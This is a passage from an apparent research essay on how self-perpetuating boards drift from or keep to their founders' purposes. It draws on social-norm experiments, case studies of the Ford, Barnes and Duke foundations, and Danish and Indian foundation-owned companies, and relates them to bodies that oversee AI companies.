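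*Uninhibited Institutionalisms* explains that Selznick and like-minded researchers studied how organisations become infused with values, meaning that people come to prize the organisation for itself, beyond the work it does. These organisations often end up quite different from what their founders intended. One of the researchers, Sheldon Messinger, followed the Townsend movement, which had campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s. After the government introduced its own pensions, the movement lost most of its members and turned to social events and selling products such as vitamins.

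These studies explain the process well but cannot show how common it is, because researchers had reason to pick organisations that had changed. Attachment to an organisation can also protect its purpose. Staff who see the mine trust as the place that publishes the truth about dangerous pits will probably resist a comfortable arrangement with the owners, even one that would pay their salaries. Selznick later argued that a central task of leadership is to build the purpose into the organisation's habits and identity.

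### Passing a norm to newcomers

Laboratory experiments can show how long such habits last after the people who began them have left. Several used an illusion that makes a still point of light in a dark room seem to move. Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, had 19 people, each alone, judge the distance 100 times. Their median estimates ranged from 0.36 to 9.62 inches, which left plenty of room for influence. Sherif (1937), in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, told people whose estimates centred on about three inches that they were underestimating, and their estimates tended to rise to five or six inches.

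In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion to create a small tradition. They put a newcomer in a room with one, two or three confederates, who were secretly working for the experimenters. The confederates said the light moved about 15 or 16 inches, while people tested without confederates said about four. After each round of judgements, a newcomer replaced one person, until all the confederates had gone. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that the exaggeration remained detectable for four or five further replacements, and then estimates tended to return to normal.

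Four or five replacements in a group of four amount to little more than one complete change of membership. On a five-seat board with ten-year terms, that many replacements would take eight to ten years.

The norm faded even though everyone conformed to some extent, because each replacement lost part of the exaggeration. Suppose each newcomer settles halfway between a natural estimate of 4 inches and the predecessor's estimate, starting at 16. The successive estimates are 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75 inches, so almost none of the exaggeration remains after four replacements. Even if each newcomer moves nine tenths of the way to the predecessor's view, half of the exaggeration disappears in about seven replacements, so a norm that runs against what newcomers would otherwise think needs nearly perfect copying to last.

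According to *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014), Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary belief, so beliefs that last must have some value of their own. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) supported this with a game in which members of a small group each named a number, without consulting one another, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. Groups taught an easy strategy kept it for many generations as newcomers replaced old members, while groups taught a more complicated one soon abandoned it. If the same holds for boards, a purpose that takes members a lot of work to apply is at risk even when nobody objects to it.

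Lynne Zucker (1977) repeated the spot-of-light experiment but varied what people believed about their situation. Some judged the light alongside another person. Others were told that they belonged to an organisation that would continue as individuals came and went. In a third version, the more experienced person also held the office of "Light Operator". The more official the setting, the more faithfully newcomers passed on the exaggerated estimate, and the better it withstood a later attempt to change it.

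Zucker's explanation was that people treat a colleague's estimate as an opinion but an office-holder's as the way the job is done. In a later review, Zucker (1987) similarly defined an institutional practice as one that people experience as a rule and that formal structures carry on, whoever fills the positions. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest another explanation, that people conform more within a group they feel they belong to. If Zucker is right, defined offices and procedures should help to preserve a founder's purpose. On the other explanation, a strong sense of membership might preserve it as well, but would also make the board more insular. In either case, the official setting preserved a false estimate, and would presumably preserve a founder's mistake or a captured board's bad habit just as well.

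### How far does a spot of light resemble a mission?

Boards resemble these laboratory groups only loosely. The participants did not care how far the light moved, and the norm came without reasons. A board has a deed that newcomers can read, and its members can choose recruits who already believe in the purpose, whereas the experimenters took whoever had signed up. These differences should make a mission last longer than an exaggerated estimate of the light's movement. But a board may also have managers who flatter it and donors it wants to please, and the laboratory groups had neither.

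Boards also differ in how soon they find out whether they were right. Caldwell and Eve asked 100 people, in chains of five, to build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and paid them more for taller towers. Each builder saw photographs of the previous two towers. The experimenters built the first two towers in each chain, with either a square or a three-legged base. Some builders knew that only height counted. The others believed that their tower would first go through structural tests, which made their pay harder to predict.

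The third, fourth and fifth builders had never seen the original towers. In the chains that began with the square design, those who expected tests still copied an average of 2.5 of its four features, compared with 1.1 among those who did not. Yet the square design produced shorter towers. The study analysed only 18 chains, so the numbers are rough. But the result matters for safety oversight, where members may go years without learning whether a decision was wise. Members' habits, good or bad, may last longer than those of a board that sees a profit figure every quarter.

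People can also pass on a rule after losing the reason for it. In one study in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants read that purple berries were unsafe for an imaginary people called Hibbles. They then summarised this as if they were parents from another people, the Glerks, telling their child, and the next participant worked from that summary. At the first step, 9 per cent simply told the Glerk child not to eat the berries. By the fourth, 44 per cent did, although nothing in the original suggested that the berries would harm a Glerk. Trustees who learn their purpose from colleagues instead of the deed could similarly keep a prohibition but forget whom it was meant to protect.

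An outgoing member's spoken explanation may preserve a practice better than written minutes. In an experiment by Schotter and Sopher that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, successive pairs of players had to coordinate on one of two options, each of which favoured a different player. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors formed stable conventions, while those who saw only the record of earlier choices kept fluctuating. But explaining a practice also gives the outgoing member a chance to pass on a private interpretation of its purpose.

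Closing a group to outsiders also does not necessarily stop its ideas from changing. Rose and Felton (1955), whose work Mesoudi and Whiten also review, had groups interpret ink blots. Groups that never exchanged members produced more new interpretations than those that did, perhaps because people who moved could repeat their earlier interpretations. An insular board might therefore drift without outside influence, as its own members come up with new ideas.

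### Channels of capture and their visible signs

Appointments are rare, but outsiders can check budgets, staff lists and published decisions every year. The signs below can all have innocent explanations, so a change over several years is stronger evidence than a single instance.

Of the ways a board can be captured, economists have modelled the prospect of a future job most directly. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) considers directors who want invitations to join other boards. In the model, the market rewards a reputation for siding with shareholders when companies are generally well governed, and for siding with managers when they are not, so strong systems become stronger and weak ones weaker. Members of an AI oversight body could face an especially narrow job market, because many of the employers interested in their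 expertise are the companies they oversee or those companies' rivals. One member of Anthropic's trust later took a job at the company.

- Information: managers decide what the body hears, and bad news arrives late or in summary. An outsider can check whether the body's reports ever rely on evidence that did not come from management, such as an audit it commissioned or interviews with employees.
- Staff: part-time members depend on whoever drafts their papers, and people on loan from the company may expect to return to it. The sign is the number of staff whom the body itself hires and pays.
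- Money: a body that must ask the company for funds each year has a reason to avoid a quarrel. Its accounts should show what share of its budget comes from the company, whether the company can cut it at short notice, and whether members hold shares or receive fees.
- Prestige: access to famous people and important meetings is pleasant, and members may fear losing it. An outsider can compare how often members appear at the company's events with how often the body has publicly disagreed with the company.
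- Future jobs: members may go easy on a possible employer. The sign is where former members work in the three years after they leave, and whether any rule makes them wait before joining the company or one of its investors.

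## Have grant-making foundations kept to their founders' purposes?

Grant-making foundations are one of the easier places to look for drift, because anyone can compare the founder's deed with the list of grants. This works only if the founder wrote down a purpose specific enough to tell whether the grants depart from it.

### Who fills the seats, and who can object

A founder can set up a foundation as a charitable trust, in which trustees hold property for a public purpose under a deed, or as a nonprofit corporation with a charter and bylaws. Either way, the founder normally picks the first board, often from relatives and business colleagues, and that board usually chooses its own successors.

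The best surveys of how boards find new members cover charities in general, not foundations. BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, found that 96 per cent of boards looked for candidates through members' own networks and 88 per cent through the chief executive's, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) is a more reliable source. It surveyed a random sample of charities and received answers from 5,115, or 41 per cent. Seventy per cent had difficulty finding board members, which helps explain why they turn to people they know. Boards that valued a candidate's friendship with sitting members were less active in all of the survey's eleven tasks except fundraising. They were also less likely to have any members from ethnic minorities.

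Boards were more active in eight of the eleven tasks when the charity's own members elected at least one director. This rare direct comparison favours having an electorate, but chief executives supplied the answers, and charities with voting members probably differ from others in ways the survey could not adjust for.

The state attorney general is generally the only outsider who can sue trustees for departing from the founder's purpose. *Donor Restrictions and UPMIFA*, a guide for nonprofit lawyers, notes that some courts have also let donors sue, others have refused, and many states have no case law on this. In England and Wales, the main regulator is the Charity Commission.

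Courts can also change the purpose. Under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a court may redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose if the original has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. One bequest was meant to pay for campaigning against slavery and helping fugitive slaves. In 1867, after slavery had ended, the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to educating freed slaves in the South and helping poor Black people in Boston. A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court change the means, such as where a charity operates or how it invests, but not the purpose.

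Many large foundations have purposes so broad that they never need either doctrine. Milway and Galligan (2020), in *The Myth of Perpetuity in Foundation Strategy*, read the founding papers and bylaws of the 50 largest private foundations in the United States and concluded that boards have more freedom than they may realise. Mintz and Hagle, in *Perpetuity or Bust*, advise a board that wants to diverge substantially from its donor's intent to consult the attorney general. This advice is prudent, but it leaves the board to decide whether a divergence is substantial.

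### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a block of company stock. Automotive History's *May 8, 1956* quotes its stated aim as "for scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Tax may have motivated the gift as much as philanthropy did. Cutlip cites a history that links the gift to the Revenue Act of 1935, which raised taxes on large inheritances.

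Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became president of the foundation when Edsel died in 1943. He later appointed a committee led by Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, to work out what the foundation should do. The committee's report, completed in 1949, proposed work on peace, democracy, the economy, education and human behaviour. The board then recruited more members from outside the family. Over the next 25 years, the foundation helped to create public television, gave $1 million to the makers of *Sesame Street* and supported civil rights organisations.

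By the mid-1970s the Ford Foundation was short of money. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the trustees, including Henry Ford II, considered closing it but decided instead to cut its budget and staff nearly in half over four years.

Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. In his letter, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that many professionals in philanthropy seemed to have forgotten it. The letter contained other grievances, but the press concentrated on that one, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*. Ford also wrote that he took pride in the foundation, Time reported. Conservative critics have treated the resignation as proof of betrayal ever since. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, believes the foundation had abandoned both Detroit and free enterprise by the time he resigned.

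The best defence of the Ford Foundation is that its founders never expressed a concrete intent for it to betray. Fleishman (2018) makes this point in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, and adds that Henry Ford II himself commissioned the mission statement and helped choose the foundation's leaders. In 1973 he still thought the Gaither report was good. Even Adam Meyerson, who led the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, called it a case of "donor neglect".

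This seems right about the charter, since almost any grant for the public welfare would satisfy it. Fleishman is less convincing when he suggests that even "neglect" is too strong. In the same 1973 interview, Ford called himself stupid for letting the foundation go, and said, "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board". So the case shows how quickly a founding family can lose control once a board begins to recruit outsiders, but it is poor evidence of drift.

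The estrangement eventually ended, without any court or regulator forcing the board to act. In 2019 the board appointed Henry Ford III, the first family member to serve since the resignation. By late 2024 the foundation had invested nearly $380 million in Detroit and the surrounding area over about a decade, according to Fortune's *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended* (2024), an article by the foundation's president and a member of the family.

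### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes left much more specific instructions. He had made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others, which he hung in a gallery at Merion, outside Philadelphia. His foundation was a school, and its charter committed it to "the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". Barnes, who died in 1951, ordered that the pictures stay exactly where they were after his death.

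Under the bylaws, Lincoln University, a historically Black institution in Pennsylvania, nominated four of the Barnes board's five trustees. Trustees choosing their own successors therefore cannot fully explain any drift.

By the 1990s the foundation needed money, and a court let it send 83 paintings on a world tour. Its neighbours sued it over bus traffic and visitor numbers. In 2002 the trustees asked Judge Stanley Ott for permission to move the collection to central Philadelphia. GlobeSt's *$150M Museum Slated for Ben Franklin Pkwy* (2002) reported that three other foundations, Pew, Lenfest and Annenberg, had offered to help raise $150 million for a new building. The trustees also asked to enlarge the board from five members to fifteen, which would reduce Lincoln's nominees to a minority.

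Ott approved the larger board in January 2004 but not yet the move. He would allow the move only if it was the least drastic deviation from Barnes's wishes. He therefore told the trustees to find out how much they could raise by selling art that was not on display, and whether the Philadelphia plan made financial sense (Super Lawyers, *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*). That December he accepted that sales alone would probably not save the foundation and approved the move.

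Art students appealed to stop the move. A citizens' group, the Friends of the Barnes, and the county government asked for a new hearing, but in 2008 Ott ruled that neither the group nor the county had standing, the legal right to bring the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008)). Broad Street Review complained that he therefore never heard the county's proposals for keeping the foundation solvent in Merion. Ott again refused a new hearing in 2011 and later ordered the objectors to pay $40,000 of the foundation's costs, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

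Defenders of the ruling argue that the move changed how the foundation pursued its purpose, but not the purpose itself. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* stresses that Ott quoted the educational purpose in the charter and never treated it as open to change. The Philadelphia building, which opened in 2012, reproduces the old galleries and Barnes's arrangement of the pictures. On this view, Barnes's instruction about the site had come to threaten the teaching it was meant to serve, because a bankrupt school could not teach anyone.

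Critics say the foundation was captured. Zaller argues in *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)* that political, commercial and philanthropic interests had effectively taken charge of it before the ruling. The terms of the rescue give this claim some support, because the $150 million was available only if the collection moved, and that condition helped make staying look impossible. No court fully tested the central factual question of whether anyone would have paid enough to keep the collection in Merion.

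The attorney general was the one official with a clear right to defend Barnes's instructions, but supported the trustees. In 2004 Ott criticised the attorney general's office for doing little more than assist the foundation's lawyers. The charter's purpose probably survived the move, but the legal check on the trustees worked badly. If the attorney general agrees with a board, a court may never hear a well-prepared opposing case.

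### The Duke Endowment

The Duke Endowment has stayed much closer to its founder's instructions. It supports colleges, hospitals, children's services and churches in North and South Carolina. James Buchanan Duke, who made his money in tobacco and electric power, created it in December 1924 with $40 million. *Power Magnate Gives Huge Sum for Education*, a newspaper report from that month, described its fifteen trustees as a self-perpetuating body, and trustees still choose their successors.

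Duke's deed directed support to Duke University, Davidson College, Furman University and Johnson C. Smith University. It also named nonprofit hospitals and children's homes in the Carolinas, rural Methodist churches in North Carolina, and retired Methodist preachers and their families. It required that a fifth of the income go back into the fund, that each trustee receive 0.2 per cent, and that the beneficiaries share the rest in set proportions, according to Wikipedia's *The Duke Endowment*.

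A century later, the Duke Endowment's trustees still meet ten times a year, as Duke required, and at one of them they read the entire deed aloud (Philanthropy Roundtable's *How the Duke Endowment maintains donor intent as a philanthropy in perpetuity*). The evidence that they have been loyal to Duke's wishes comes partly from Duke University, which receives money from the endowment, and partly from the Roundtable, which promotes respect for donors' intentions. Neither source is disinterested, although the Roundtable has been quick to publicise foundations that it thinks have strayed.

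Duke also gave the trustees "uncontrolled discretion" to redirect money to similar charitable purposes. Some adaptation was unavoidable because American orphanages of the kind that existed in 1924 have mostly disappeared. A trustee who now pays for other kinds of care for children without parents is serving the same need, and serving it better than by insisting on orphanages. This change is easy to justify because the deed identifies the people the money should help.

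The annual reading may help, but the list of beneficiaries probably matters more. A college that did not receive its usual share would notice within a year and has lawyers who could contest it. The Ford Foundation's charter named nobody who could complain in that way. The drawback of Duke's approach is that the trustees must keep supporting the same four universities and one denomination in one part of the country, even if the need is greater elsewhere.

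### What happens to grants over time

Renée Irvin and Eren Kavvas studied the records of 424 American family foundations, some operating as far back as 1955. All had lasted at least ten years. Their assets averaged just over $6 million, and most were far smaller than Ford or Duke. Irvin reported in The Conversation's *Family foundations change their priorities over time* that 65 per cent still supported organisations near the founder's home 25 years after the first grants in the data. The longer a foundation had existed, the more its priorities had changed. Support for religious causes, especially Christian ones, declined. Grants for conservation, civil rights and women's rights became more common, and in recent decades so did grants addressing homelessness, racial inequality and climate change.

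This is the best evidence that change is normal, though it measures change in grants, not departure from a written purpose. A foundation whose charter allows any charitable cause can move its grants from a hospital to a river while staying within its charter. The boards usually included the founders' descendants, so family membership did not prevent the change.

A founder's presence may not prevent drift either. Ward and Lungeanu found that family foundations generally spread their grants over more fields as time passed. But foundations where a founder served with their children were more diversified than those that siblings ran later, according to Kellogg Insight's *All in the Family*. Some of what looks like drift after a founder's death may therefore begin during the founder's life and with their support.

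Attitudes have also changed. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), which surveyed hundreds of family philanthropies, describes and welcomes a shift from a "donor-centric mindset to a community-centric one". A trustee who shares that outlook may consider it good practice to give the founder's wishes less weight.

### Do foundations drift to the left?

Conservative writers often claim that perpetual foundations generally move leftward. Philanthropy Daily makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that liberals took over the foundations of John D. MacArthur, J. Howard Pew, Andrew Carnegie and Henry Ford. Its writer knows of no perpetual foundation that liberals created and conservatives took over. Irvin's data offer some support, since the smaller foundations also moved toward progressive causes, with no visible shift to the right.

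Other cited figures show that foundations lean politically, but not that they have drifted from their founders' purposes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Politics of Giving* reported that 98 per cent of political donations by employees of the 25 wealthiest foundations in 2007 and 2008 went to Democrats. The Capital Research Center found that the share was 97 per cent at 15 top foundations in 2019–20. Both figures cover donations by staff, not trustees, and the earlier one leaves out gifts under $200. The Capital Research Center also analysed the 200 largest funders of work on "democracy" and classed 100 private foundations as liberal and 19 as conservative. But that list includes the foundations of George Soros and Pierre Omidyar, which are liberal because their founders are.

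Whatever their staff believe, the largest foundations give most of their money to causes other than social justice. Social justice accounted for only about a tenth of grants by the 1,000 largest foundations over 11 years, according to Public News Service (2017), which took the figures from a group that wants the share to rise.

The Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee, by contrast, has stayed conservative for decades after its founders' deaths. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Perpetuity at the Bradley, Weinberg, and Foellinger foundations* presents all three as perpetual foundations that kept their donors' aims. The Roundtable credits committed trustees, careful review of grants, and a good record of what the donors wanted. Because these three successes and the four failures were chosen as examples, they cannot establish how often foundations keep to their donors' aims.

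A simpler explanation for much of the pattern could be that each generation of trustees moves closer to the average politics of the people available as trustees and staff. Suppose politics runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, that average is 4, and each generation settles halfway between it and the previous generation. A founder at 8 would have successors at 6, 5 and 4.5. A founder at 1 would have successors at 2.5, 3.25 and about 3.6, a move to the right. Most big industrialists of the early twentieth century were well to the right of today's foundation professionals, so their foundations would move left even if nobody had planned a takeover.

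If that is correct, foundations with very left-wing founders should become more moderate over the next few decades. Most of the large ones are too young to tell. A fair test would take a random sample of foundations from one period, including those that closed, and have people who did not know the founders' politics classify the grants. The leftward rule would be doubtful if moves to the right were about as common as moves to the left. If foundations whose trustees are appointed by outsiders had moved just as far, co-optation would be the wrong explanation. For now, it looks likely that older American foundations tend to move left, but not that self-perpetuating boards do so as a general rule.

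### Closing on purpose

A founder who distrusts future trustees can require the foundation to close by a set date. Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told his trustees in 1928 to spend everything, including the capital, within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the Rosenwald Fund closed in 1948, having helped to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. Rosenwald thought that permanent institutions grow bureaucratic and that later generations would provide for their own needs. He also doubted that later trustees would carry out his wishes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022).

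John M. Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer who funded conservative ideas, had a more political reason. James Piereson, who ran Olin's foundation, recalled that Henry Ford II's resignation persuaded Olin that people who did not share his principles would eventually gain control. Olin told his trustees to spend the money within their working lifetimes, and the foundation closed in 2005. Fleishman finds it astonishing that donors drew this lesson from Ford. But to draw it, Olin only had to believe that a founder's grandson could sit on a board for decades and still fail to persuade the other trustees, whether or not they had broken a promise.

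Closing also let Olin's trustees spend faster. According to Philanthropy Daily, the endowment peaked at $118 million and the foundation routinely gave away 18 to 20 per cent of it a year. Twenty per cent of the peak endowment is about $24 million. A foundation paying out the legal minimum of 5 per cent would need an endowment of about $470 million to give away as much.

*Limited Life Foundations* (Ostrower, 2009) used a survey of 850 foundations with paid staff to compare those planning to close with perpetual ones. Among foundations whose donors had died, 91 per cent of those planning to close said that following the donor's wishes was very important, compared with 65 per cent of perpetual ones. When asked about recent grants, 58 per cent of the closing foundations and 37 per cent of the perpetual ones called the donor's interests a very important criterion. The gap in attitudes remained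 after adjusting for the foundations' size and age, but there was no significant gap where the donor was still alive. Donors who care most about obedience may be the ones who set a closing date, so the date itself may have had little effect.

Closing dates may be becoming more common. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2020) found that nearly half of the surveyed organisations that began in the 2010s had set a time limit from the start, compared with about 20 per cent of those from the 1980s. Survivorship bias could explain part of the increase. If 40 of every 100 foundations from the 1980s had planned to close and half of those had already done so, only 25 per cent of the 80 left to survey would have a limit. Congress has left the choice to founders, and in 1969 the Senate voted down a proposal to limit every foundation to 25 years.

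Spending down suits a founder who wants to pay for something that will outlast the money, such as a school building or a generation of scholars. It would have suited Duke poorly, because he wanted to support hospitals indefinitely, and it is harder still to apply to a body meant to oversee a company for as long as the company exists.

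## How have foundations that control companies performed over decades?

Some foundations already oversee companies indefinitely. In a foundation-owned company, the foundation's board acts as the owner, and in Denmark the founder's gift of the controlling stake is irrevocable.

Control depends on votes, which need not match the money invested. Some Danish companies have two classes of shares, so the foundation keeps most of the votes while outside investors supply much of the capital. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the shares, but a separate trust holds nearly all the votes.

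Hansmann and Thomsen compared the mostly self-perpetuating boards of 96 Danish foundations with those of ordinary listed companies. The foundations' directors were 64 on average, nearly ten years older than the companies' directors, and only 7 per cent were under 50. They also served longer, and a larger share of them were Danish. Employees have a legal right to elect a third of the foundations' board members, but used it in only 21 per cent of the foundations studied.

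The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations and can enforce their charters. It receives their audited accounts, which must disclose deals involving conflicts of interest. It cannot overrule business decisions, and it can replace directors only for gross violations. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case, which involved a foundation created to evade creditors. In Germany, each state has its own supervisor. A model law described by Philea (2026), a European association of foundations, would require at least three board members but let each country choose its form of supervision.

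### Do these companies last longer?

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies. They estimated that 30 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The estimate combines ten years of data on companies of different ages, rather than following the same companies for 40 years.

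Foundation-owned companies have survived longer than others partly because a typical founder sets up the foundation some 30 years after starting the business, so the company has already lasted that long. Among companies that had reached age 30, though, about 70 per cent of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at age 60, compared with 20 per cent of the rest.

Size could explain some of that, since the foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38. The study therefore ran further comparisons that adjusted for size, profitability and industry. The table shows the results for companies that had not made a loss the year before.

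| Foundation-owned companies compared with: | All other companies | Others with at least 100 employees | Family-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of closing or being absorbed in a given year | 36% lower | 58% lower | 28% lower, but could be chance |
| Managers leaving per year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer, borderline |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |

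The family-owned companies are probably the fairest comparison, because they also have a committed owner, and it is uncertain whether foundation-owned companies survive longer than they do. The study also counted a company as gone if another company absorbed it. Foundation charters commonly require the board to keep control, so some of the survival gap may exist only because foundations refuse to sell.

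The boards did sometimes act on poor results, though. After a loss-making year, foundation-owned companies lost on average about 0.07 more managers than family-owned ones, perhaps because it is easier to dismiss an employee than a relative.

Thomsen and colleagues accept that differences between founders could explain some of these results. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine foundations that control companies had helped to fund the research project, which the original article had not mentioned. One was the Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose name is also on Thomsen's professorship, according to Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. Replication by researchers without such ties would be valuable, though the funding doesn't make the figures wrong.

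The evidence on profits is also favourable and hard to interpret. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The foundation-owned companies performed at least as well from 2001 to 2020. They also made better acquisitions, judged by share price reactions, although one would expect managers with no fear of a takeover to waste money on expansion. The paper concludes only that foundations can compete with other owners, not that they are better. Foundations helped to fund this study too.

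### Distance from management

If outsiders cannot remove a foundation's directors, something else must keep them attentive. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, proposed that "managerial distance", the separation of the foundation's board from the company's management, helps do this. Directors who do not run the company should be better able to judge its results as an owner would and to resist its managers' influence.

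In the 2018 version of the study, which covers 110 companies, a foundation scores one point for each of the following:

- No more than two of its board members also sit on the company's board.
- Private investors own some of the company's shares.
- The company's other shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- It has a different address from the company.
- Its charter includes a general charitable purpose.

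The maximum score is five, because the second and third conditions cannot both be met. Each additional point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 5 per cent. Each point was also associated with 1.6 times the odds of replacing the chief executive, and this association was stronger where profits were poor.

Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 per cent on their assets, compared with 3.8 per cent for the rest. Returns were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's board, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board, and below average when nobody did. A foundation board with no inside knowledge may have trouble telling whether managers are doing well. In 39 per cent of cases the two boards were identical, so the directors were supervising themselves. The OpenAI Foundation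 has a similar problem, because most of its directors also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

Higher profits could instead be the cause of higher scores, since a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation or attract outside investors. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with 84 companies for which they had earlier data. The 1998 scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. This supports their explanation, but a single year's profit is a noisy measure. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the relationship nearly disappeared. That test was also inconclusive, because few foundations changed their arrangements during the study.

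The correlation also doesn't show which kind of distance matters. None of the six conditions had a clear effect of its own when they were tested together. Foundations with a full-time chief executive, which should have been more independent, had less profitable companies. Schröder and Thomsen's later international study points the other way on stock-market listing. It found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones.

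A 1988 Danish law let savings banks become companies controlled by foundations, and required more than half of each foundation's board to come from the bank's board. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, partly because their foundations had supervised them badly. The overlap between the boards may not have been the only cause, because the banks also lacked a famous founder whose wishes the directors might have felt bound to honour. Parliament removed the requirement in 2011.

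### What survival leaves out

Many Danish charters, like the Hempel Foundation's, put the company's continuation first and charity second. If the company is still trading after 80 years, that is some evidence that the foundation has served the first purpose, but it doesn't show whether the foundation has served the second. Danish law sets no minimum for charitable giving. None of these studies compared a foundation's actions with the terms of its charter.

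Schröder and Thomsen report separate findings that foundation-owned companies do better on environmental and social measures. These measures are closer to a test of purpose, but a standard rating cannot show whether a board followed its founder's instructions. For a body meant to restrain a company, commercial success could even be a sign that the body failed, if the company grew by doing what the body should have stopped.

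### Novo Nordisk

In 2025 the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. Novo Nordisk's board replaced the chief executive in May, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly. Novo Nordisk (2025) explained on 21 October that the board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The chair, the vice chair and five other independent directors announced that they would not stand for re-election.

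Novo Nordisk's shareholders elected four new directors on 14 November. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, already chaired the foundation that controls the company and had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. The foundation controlled 77 per cent of the votes (BNN Bloomberg, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*, 2025), enough to win even if every other shareholder had voted against it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79 per cent of the company, abstained (The Financial Express, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote*, 2025).

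BioSpace's *Novo foundation replaces pharma's board revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that an analyst called the change "a bit of a coup", a description Sørensen rejected. He planned to stay for two or three years and agreed that the foundation should not be this involved permanently. For now, he chairs both the foundation's board and the company's. Sharing a chair would not by itself lose the foundation a point on Hansmann and Thomsen's index, because the index counts shared directors regardless of which posts they hold.

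The share price had already fallen 36 per cent in 2025 when the foundation acted. In February 2026 the company forecast that sales would fall by 5 to 13 per cent that year, largely because of lower prices and competition. Shareholders re-elected Sørensen in March (Novo Nordisk (2026)). It is hard to judge the new board by any of this, because drugs take years to develop and the board inherited most of its problems.

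By intervening, the foundation probably served its purpose of giving the company a stable base, and it showed that a self-perpetuating owner can act forcefully. But no outsider could have corrected the foundation if it was wrong. Investors could only complain or sell their shares, and the Danish Business Authority has no power over a lawful choice of directors.

The people who might criticise such a decision also tend to know one another. Sten Scheibye, a former head of the medical company Coloplast, chaired Novo Nordisk, its foundation and two other foundations (Grønnemann, *Sten Scheibye indstiller karrieren som formand*, 2026). The chief executive whom Novo Nordisk replaced in May 2025 is due to become chair of Lundbeck, another Danish drug company (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief will run the foundation that owns much of Lundbeck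 (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Denmark is small and few people there have run a large drug company, so this overlap may be hard to avoid.

### Tata Trusts

Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, holds about 66 per cent of Tata Sons, the company at the top of the Tata business group. Its trustees choose their own successors, and their custom was to try to decide unanimously. Ratan Tata, who had led the trusts for decades, died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata became chair.

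The consensus broke down on 11 September 2025. Four trustees refused to renew Vijay Singh as one of the trusts' representatives on the Tata Sons board, while Noel Tata and Venu Srinivasan supported him. The four wanted to send Mehli Mistry, who was one of them, but the other two objected. Mistry's term as a trustee expired in October. Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh voted against renewing it, and Mistry left. The disputes continued into 2026.

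Outsiders had more influence in India than in Denmark. Two senior government ministers met leading figures from the trusts and Tata Sons in October 2025, although they had no formal say over the appointments. The state of Maharashtra, where the main trusts are registered, had just limited life trustees to a quarter of a charity's board unless its deed provides otherwise. The state's charity commissioner can also examine changes of trustee. Mistry asked to be heard before any decision on such a change but then withdrew from the dispute, so the commissioner never had to rule on it. These powers could have corrected an improper appointment or removal, but they could not settle which faction understood the founders' purpose better.

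### The Hershey Trust

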